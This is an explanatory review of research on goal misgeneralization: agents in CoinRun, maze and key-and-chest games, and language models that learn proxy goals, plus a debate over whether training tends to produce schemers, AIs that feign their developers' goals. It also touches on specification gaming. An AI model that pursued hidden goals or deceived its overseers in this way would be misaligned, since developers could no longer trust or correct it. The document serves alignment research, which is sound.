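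"Go to the right-hand end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Besides the policy, the training algorithm produces a critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the wall, just before passing through. One training run had therefore produced a policy that fits "move right" and a critic that fits "reach the wall", and neither matches the intended goal.

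### Cheese, keys and chests

In the second game, a mouse earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random during testing. The trained mouse found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

In the third game, the unintended goal is a means to the intended one. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

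In a training level with, say, two keys and four chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that collects every key it can find and opens chests along the way does well. In a test level with four keys and two chests, two of the keys are useless, and fetching them only delays the reward. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of a run trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent is carrying.

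Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to collect keys partly because they come across keys more often than they open chests. A goal that an agent achieves often is easier to learn than one it achieves rarely, if the two go together in training.

### How this differs from other failures

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy acts in a goal-directed way in a new situation but earns little reward there. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that situation. Their provisional test of capability is whether a little further training, or a different prompt, would get the system to do the task well. Their definition applies to any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.

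An experiment in a simulated three-dimensional world shows the difference between a wrong goal and a loss of capability. An agent earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes from run to run, and loses points for visiting a wrong one. During training it often has a partner that knows the order, so following the partner works well. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent pursued the wrong goal, competently following the partner around the obstacles while it kept losing points.

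The second failure is much worse. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad partner ended well below zero. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to change course. Another team had built this agent to study how agents learn from others, so Shah and colleagues had not designed it to fail.

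Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the designer's reward function rewards the wrong thing. If the designer of CoinRun had rewarded distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have scored well, and the designer would have needed to change the reward. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the reward function was correct, and the agent that ran past the coin scored badly. Researchers often call a mismatch between the designer's wishes and the reward "outer misalignment", and a mismatch between the reward and the agent's behaviour "inner misalignment".

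It can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from incorrect feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters would have preferred the advice on stealing, the feedback was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralization.

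A clearer example, with a language model, involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked problems in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each problem, the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknown letters before answering. The rules "ask about every unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering" both fit all ten problems. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt also included a written instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the model's behaviour followed the pattern in the examples.

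Neither definition specifies how badly an agent must do to count as having failed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave "low reward" undefined, and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value either. A mouse that wastes a few steps and a system that does serious damage could both meet the definitions.

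### Levels that separate two goals

Whether training can correct an agent with the wrong goal depends on which levels it contains. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare an intended goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. For a goal R and a level θ, let best(R, θ) be the set of policies with the highest expected return in that level when R supplies the rewards. The level is non-distinguishing if

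best(proxy, θ) ⊆ best(intended, θ),

which means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in such a level, so training there gives it no reason to change.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Suppose the cheese is five steps from the mouse, in a dead end off the route to the corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, which applies from the second move on, the best return is 0.9⁴, about 0.656. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.656.

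The words "at least one" matter when there are several ways to pursue the proxy. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, some corner-seeking mice will find the cheese and others will miss it. The level counts as distinguishing, but training there may not correct a mouse that takes the route with the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use the full name "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". When C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but when C is larger, a level can be neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some true reward, though never more than C.

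The definition requires behavior that is ideal for the proxy goal to be ideal for the intended goal, but not the reverse. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to the corner and the run continues after the mouse eats it. Every mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner, the proxy goal, also gets the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. A mouse that eats the cheese and stops there is ideal for the intended goal but never reaches the corner. Training does not need to correct that mouse, because it is doing what the designer wants.

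Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter and symmetrical condition. They say that goal-environment ambiguity exists between two goals if, for every distribution σ available in training,

best(goal 1, σ) = best(goal 2, σ).

By this standard, the maze with the cheese on the path is not ambiguous, because stopping at the cheese is optimal for only one of the goals. One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers on the training data. The answers differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues also prove that this kind of ambiguity can defeat any training method that does not favor some equally capable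 agents over others.

Both conditions concern optimal policies, but real agents can misgeneralize without meeting them exactly. An agent that valued only keys would have no reason to open a chest, so collecting keys is not strictly equivalent to opening chests, even when keys are scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary training levels, and they describe those levels as only approximately non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so an agent can learn to pursue a proxy goal if doing so loses only a little reward.

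### Why 100,000 levels were not enough

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Its designers wanted agents to learn general skills, because an agent trained on a few fixed levels can memorise a sequence of moves. The 100,000 training levels varied in their layouts and dangers, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the training in these experiments contained no levels that distinguished seeking the coin from running right. Another 100,000 levels from the same generator would have added none, and an agent that runs right would have scored highly on a held-out test of new levels.

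Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires variety in training. An agent that had memorised its moves would fail in a new level by getting stuck or dying. These agents learned from random layouts to cope with unfamiliar levels, and they used this skill to run past the coin. Varying the coin's position relative to the end of the level could have corrected this behaviour, and moving the coin in even a small share of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

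The study treats this as underspecification in the sense used by D'Amour and colleagues, where the agent will learn the intended goal only if its inductive bias happens to favour that goal.

### Does the agent have a goal at all?

One objection is that these agents have no goals, only policies. A trained policy converts what is on the screen into a move, and it can do this without representing a coin or a corner as something to aim for. Saying that the agent "pursues the wrong goal" might then mean only that it makes the wrong moves.

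*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this idea a formal basis. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns will generally not adapt, while the training process that produced it would have found another policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not.

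Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that the system's behaviour be consistent with a goal, meaning that it performs some task well. They do not assume that the system represents the goal internally or wants to achieve it. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an early report of the CoinRun results by jbkjr and Langosco, takes a similar approach. It uses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

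Langosco and colleagues later adopted a test for when such a description is justified, from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer compares two explanations of a system's path, or trajectory, τ. One is that the system is an agent trying to maximise some reward function R. The other is that it is a device d, which follows fixed rules for reacting to its inputs. The observer does not know which goal or which rules apply, so each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they seemed beforehand:

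p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over goals,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over devices.

If the first number is larger, the path looks goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with coloured balloons. The test classed running in circles and following walls as device behaviour, since a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" explains them well. It classed a direct route to a distant balloon as agent behaviour.

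By this reasoning, a system can be purely reactive and still be best described as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

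Langosco and colleagues applied the test to paths on a 20-by-20 grid. When a path went straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the observed moves were about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the test gave only a 7% probability that the system was an agent. The test therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a loss of capability.

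This is limited support for calling the game-playing agents goal-directed. The researchers generated the paths on the grid using rules that imitated the kinds of failure they had seen, rather than taking the paths from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments and that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose. The devices in the comparison also reacted only to the kind of square in front of them, so a richer set might have explained the paths better. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions.

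Kenton and colleagues also object that the test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They argue that to find out whether a system is directed at an outcome, one has to change how its actions lead to outcomes and see whether it adapts.

Several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent in the third game as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 report, asked whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" might fit too. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained to find cheese in the upper right part of a maze, and reports that the network pursues several goals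 depending on the context. Eleven channels, or groups of internal values, about halfway through the network mostly track where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with ones recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse that the network controls behaved differently. The cheese may therefore still influence a mouse that often walks past it, and "go to the corner" is at best a summary of what the network does.

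The objection is a good reason to be cautious about what is inside the network, but the experimental finding stands whether or not the objection is right. A designer who sees an agent skilfully reach the wrong place needs to predict where it will go next, whatever we call its aim. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this prediction problem by testing agents in new environments with two objects each. The researchers record how often the agents choose each object and examine how well an agent's training history predicts those choices.

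### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers someone's goal by looking for a reward function that explains their observed choices. Behaviour never determines that function uniquely. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best choices unchanged in every situation, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a second kind, which Amin and Singh described in 2016, where two reward functions explain all the observed behaviour but have different best actions in other situations.

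Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights for a customer named Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features: cost, number of stops and whether the flight is overnight. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2 instead. The table shows how both sets of weights score the flights in one of her past choices.

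| Flight | Alice's weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, overnight (her choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, overnight | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, daytime | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first, and they also give the same result for the only other choice the assistant has seen. Both times, she picked the only non-stop flight, so her choices show little except that she dislikes stops. If the assistant later has to choose between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive overnight one, both non-stop, it will book the expensive one.

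In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the reward, whereas the designer in CoinRun knows the reward but cannot tell which goal the agent's behaviour will fit in new levels. The ambiguity remains in both cases because all the candidate rewards or goals fit the behaviour seen so far. Seeing Alice choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights would rule out the learned weights, but not the weights −1, −5 and 2, which also explain her past choices and would still lead the assistant to prefer overnight flights.

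## What decides which of the fitting solutions is learned?

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias and chance determine which one it learns. Neural networks tend to rely on simple or prominent features, and reinforcement learning agents tend to learn goals that they achieve often. Earlier training can also make a model favor some solutions over others. When two solutions are about equally easy to learn, the random seed can determine which one the model learns. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the goals of future AI systems.

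### Same error, different functions

D'Amour and colleagues isolate the role of chance in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has a single hidden layer of neurons. The researchers draw that layer's weights, a matrix W, at random and never change them, so each neuron computes a fixed random feature of the input x. Training adjusts only the weights θ that combine these features:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

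where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron. With more neurons than training examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit every example exactly. The researchers take the smallest, which is also the one that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds when θ starts at zero.

The rule for breaking ties is therefore the same in every run, and only the draw of W varies. For very large networks and datasets, any two draws give the same error on new data from the training distribution, but the functions they produce are "nearly as orthogonal as they can be" for that level of error. The two functions share almost nothing beyond the resemblance to the true relationship needed to reach that error.

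D'Amour and colleagues exploit this difference by adding the same small vector to every test input, in a direction chosen to harm one particular network. That network's error roughly triples, while the error of a network with an independent draw of W barely changes. Finding the harmful direction requires knowing W, and an accidental shift of the same size would be unlikely to point that way. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, a shift in a random direction did almost no harm. D'Amour and colleagues' analysis therefore proves that equally accurate networks can be vulnerable to different shifts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary shifts will harm them.

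### Simple, prominent and frequent

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest pattern that fits. It helps explain why large networks, which could memorise their training examples, usually find general rules instead. It can also lead them to rely on an easy feature that works only on familiar data, a problem that Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning in 2020. A year later, Pezeshki and colleagues described a mechanism called gradient starvation, in which easily learned features suppress the learning of others.

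A small made-up example shows how this works. A classifier sees two features that both match the label every time, but the first is three times as strong in the input. Its score for the correct label is 3w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it learns. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, each training step changes a weight in proportion to

(strength of the feature) × (1 − p).

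If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂, so the first feature contributes nine times as much to the score as the second. As the score rises, p approaches 1 and learning almost stops for both features. If learning stops at a score of 5, w₂ has reached only 0.5. Without the first feature, w₂ would need to be 5 to reach that score. The two features are equally reliable in training, but the classifier's prediction will match the first if they disagree.

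How often an agent achieves a goal also affects whether it learns that goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring more frequent success, as collecting keys did in the game with locked chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love. They also cite 2010 work by Singh and colleagues, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. In such cases, learning the proxy is a better strategy than learning the intended goal.

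### Colour or shape?

It can be hard to tell which feature an agent has learned to look for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 tests, excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The obvious interpretation is that such agents generalise by colour more readily than by shape.

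Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

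They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. The researchers could check whether an agent with unusual preferences was still competent by counting its steps to an object, since a trained agent took about 4 and a randomly moving one took 96. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

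The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow shows up in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line with either. An agent that relies on the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the agents that chose the green line relied on the green channel, where both objects are visible. If they are right, the apparent preference for shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

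To test this idea, they trained another 100 agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. When the agents could choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the channel accounts for much of that variation but not all of it. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape.

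To look for rare behaviour, the researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one seed in 500 produces such an agent, a developer who retrains ten times has about a 2% chance of seeing one. Luck in the test can't explain a strong preference, because each preference was measured in 1,000 mazes, although a search through this many results will find some extreme cases.

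### Two rules of grammar

Language models can face the same kind of choice. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule in English, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question starts with "Does", but moving the first auxiliary produces one that starts with "Doesn't". The training questions included none where the two rules give different answers.

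Every model got all the held-out questions right, but how the models handled the new kind of question depended on a second training task, copying statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause such as "who doesn't sing" between the subject and its verb, the models failed to learn the correct rule in every run, across 50 random seeds. When all of the statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule.

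Copying a statement doesn't show a model how to form a question, so both rules still fitted all the training data. Qin and colleagues argue that the interrupted statements favoured the correct rule because a model has to keep track of sentence structure to predict them efficiently. Training data can therefore change which solution a model learns without ruling out the other.

Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made the result depend more on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on the new questions. Others kept swinging between the rules during training, even though their accuracy on familiar questions was stable. Models memorised particular patterns when the sentence structures varied little, and settled on a general rule when they varied a lot. But the kind of sentence determined which rule they learned, so variety alone did not guarantee the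 correct one.

Larger networks did not always learn the correct rule either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results for 80 seeds on the same task. When 90% of the relevant training data favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on the new questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, whether or not it was the correct one. An average over seeds would hide this split because it would fall between the two groups.

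### Traces of earlier goals

Developers often train a system in stages, so the preferences it learns in one stage can affect what it learns in the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 had one goal throughout training and 96 switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that was never a goal in training.

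These 108 agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so their rewards did not determine which of two objects they should choose. Their choices were still fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could describe its preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

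Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, in line with earlier findings about this type of network. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Agents also retained preferences from earlier training: one trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened the learning of the new feature. In such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

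Brown and Young developed a method, latent policy gradients, to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. It assumes that an object's value to the agent is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and that the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Ten numbers, the latent variables, determine these values. A program simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, much as real training adjusts the network's 4.8 million parameters. The second stage starts with the final numbers from the first.

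The method also has 57 settings, which are the same for all agents. They describe how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. Brown and Young choose the settings that make the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. If there is no second object in the maze and a stage runs to completion, its effect on the value of any object or feature x is

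change in value of x = (1/τ − v) · sim(x, g) / sim(g, g).

Here g is the goal of that stage, v is the value of g before the stage begins, and 1/τ is the value at which learning stops. The similarity sim(x, g) comes from the fitted settings and measures how strongly training on g affects x. If the agent already values g from earlier training, 1/τ − v is small, so it learns little more.

The table shows what this formula predicts for two agents, using the study's fitted settings and starting all values at zero for simplicity.

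| Feature | Trained on red crosses only | Trained on red diamonds, then red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.60 |

Both agents give a red cross the same total value, about 1.43, so a test with red crosses would not distinguish them. But the agent that trained on diamonds first still values diamonds more than crosses. It already valued red, which also earned it rewards in the second stage, so it learned less about the new shape. Psychologists who study animal learning call this effect blocking. Among the real agents, too, the one trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued the cross shape much less than the one trained only on red crosses.

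Across all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated runs in which the agent reached neither object. The method also gave useful predictions for agents trained in two stages when its settings were fitted only to agents trained in one. Its error on the main measure was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing, 0.204 for a version that considered only the last stage, and 0.153 for a version that ignored the order of the stages. The order therefore explained little of the overall variation, though it mattered a lot for some agents.

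Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can change such preferences, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than a comparison between any two agents.

### Counting the wrong goals

One argument is that training will probably produce a bad goal, because many goals fit the training data and only a few are acceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of this argument on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI might pursue something other than the aim of its training because "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or more likely a mixture of many things. These preferences all lead to a red barn in training,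 but they could lead a much more intelligent system to do very different things. On another page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they conclude that such a system "likely won't steer toward anything good".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object to this style of reasoning. They mainly criticize a related argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

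Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Only one function answers every problem correctly, but the number of functions that get those 992 right, whatever they answer elsewhere, has more than 430 million digits. If training picked one of these at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, yet real networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, so it can't be equally likely to produce every function that fits.

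Defenders of counting, including some who commented on the essay, answer that one should count a network's parameter settings, or the programs that implement a function, instead of the functions. Suppose programs are strings of 20 bits, and one rule takes 8 bits to write while another takes 12. The leftover bits can be anything, so 2¹² = 4,096 programs implement the first rule and only 2⁸ = 256 implement the second. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and it no longer predicts that networks will fail at addition. It might still predict a wrong goal, if the intended goal is more complex than its rivals, but that depends on which goals are simple for a neural network, which can't be determined by counting alone.

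*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that takes a middle position, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, the share of acceptable goals depends on how we describe the space of possible goals.

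One commenter replied that acceptable goals would make up a tiny share of goals under almost any description not designed to favour them. The post's author answered that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it departs from how developers train these systems.

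The experiments support Belrose and Pope's view that training does not sample uniformly from the solutions that fit. Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure, although countless strange goals would still have fitted those levels. An agent that picked among these goals at random would probably not have learned to seek the coin. Most of the wrong goals researchers have found in these games are also easy to understand, such as going to a corner or following a colour.

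But the experiments don't support Belrose and Pope's further claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". A strong bias can also consistently favour the wrong solution, as it did in CoinRun and in all 50 grammar models that had no interrupted sentences to copy. Belrose and Pope's addition example concerns new problems of the same kind as those in training. A held-out test covers such problems, but the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin would have passed that kind of test too.

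Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a precise goal beyond its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Because the two nearly always coincide in nature, Belrose and Pope argue that the question has no exact answer and that evolution did not need one. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. A developer who trains an AI system has the same task, but has to know in advance which situations the system is likely to meet.

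## How much training diversity does it take to rule out a wrong goal?

In simple games, agents can learn the intended goal when only 1% or 2% of their training levels penalise the wrong one, but some games need about 10%. The share depends on the game, how strongly the learner favours the wrong goal and how long it trains. Adding levels that vary only in other ways does not push the agent towards the intended goal. Methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward can work with a much smaller share, if the search can reach and identify the levels that penalise the wrong goal.

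### Coins, cheese and monsters

Langosco and colleagues trained new CoinRun agents after moving the coin to a random reachable place in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made agents run past the coin far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. The researchers separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck, so that ordinary incompetence would not be mistaken for pursuit of the wrong goal.

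Such a small share may have been enough partly because the agents already had a slight tendency to go for the coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it were invisible. The tendency did not show up in the critic, whose estimates of future reward were about the same with and without a coin in view.

Ruling out the wrong goal took much more variety in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese. One possible reason is that when the cheese is always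 near the corner, a mouse loses little by going there first and then looking for it.

Shah and colleagues fixed a wrong goal by making training episodes longer. Their agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. Later, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless.

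The researchers trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200. The agent trained on 25-step runs kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it gathered fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step runs. The agent trained on 100-step runs had encountered a world without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

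The 25-step agent had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its rewards contained the information it needed. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have scored well in such short runs, so training provided little signal to correct that preference.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent rewarded for chopping down trees did not encounter a shortage of them until it had caused one. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, and the agent kept learning in the same world without a reset. At first it chopped so rarely that there were usually ten trees. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees never grew back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

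### When a wrong goal is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse mathematically how rare the corrective levels can be before training may miss them. They call the share of C-distinguishing levels α in training and β in deployment, where β is larger. The other levels are non-distinguishing, so an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing in them. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

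Their first theorem says that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one of these near-optimal policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β·C short of the best possible return there.

The proof is short. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole return, in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

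(1 − α)·0 + α·1 = α,

which is within the tolerance.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2% and the best policy has an average return of 0.80. A policy that pursues the proxy averages at least 0.79, which counts as near-optimal because the threshold is 0.78. The difference between the two policies would be at most 0.01 on a held-out test with the same mix of levels. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the proxy policy loses more than 0.45 on average after deployment.

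The theorem leaves out inductive bias and chance, so it shows that training could produce such a policy, not that it will.

A share above the tolerance does not guarantee safety either. If pursuing the proxy costs an amount c in every distinguishing level, the average loss in training is α·c, so the policy stops being near-optimal only when

α > ε/c.

With a tolerance of 2%, ruling out a proxy that loses 0.5 on each distinguishing level requires such levels to make up more than 4% of training. If the proxy loses only 0.1 on each, they must make up more than 20%. Mildly harmful goals are therefore harder to remove this way than very harmful ones.

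### Three mazes, two thresholds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Their baseline method was domain randomization, which trains an agent on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The table shows roughly what share this method needed before agents did well when tested on distinguishing levels.

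| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

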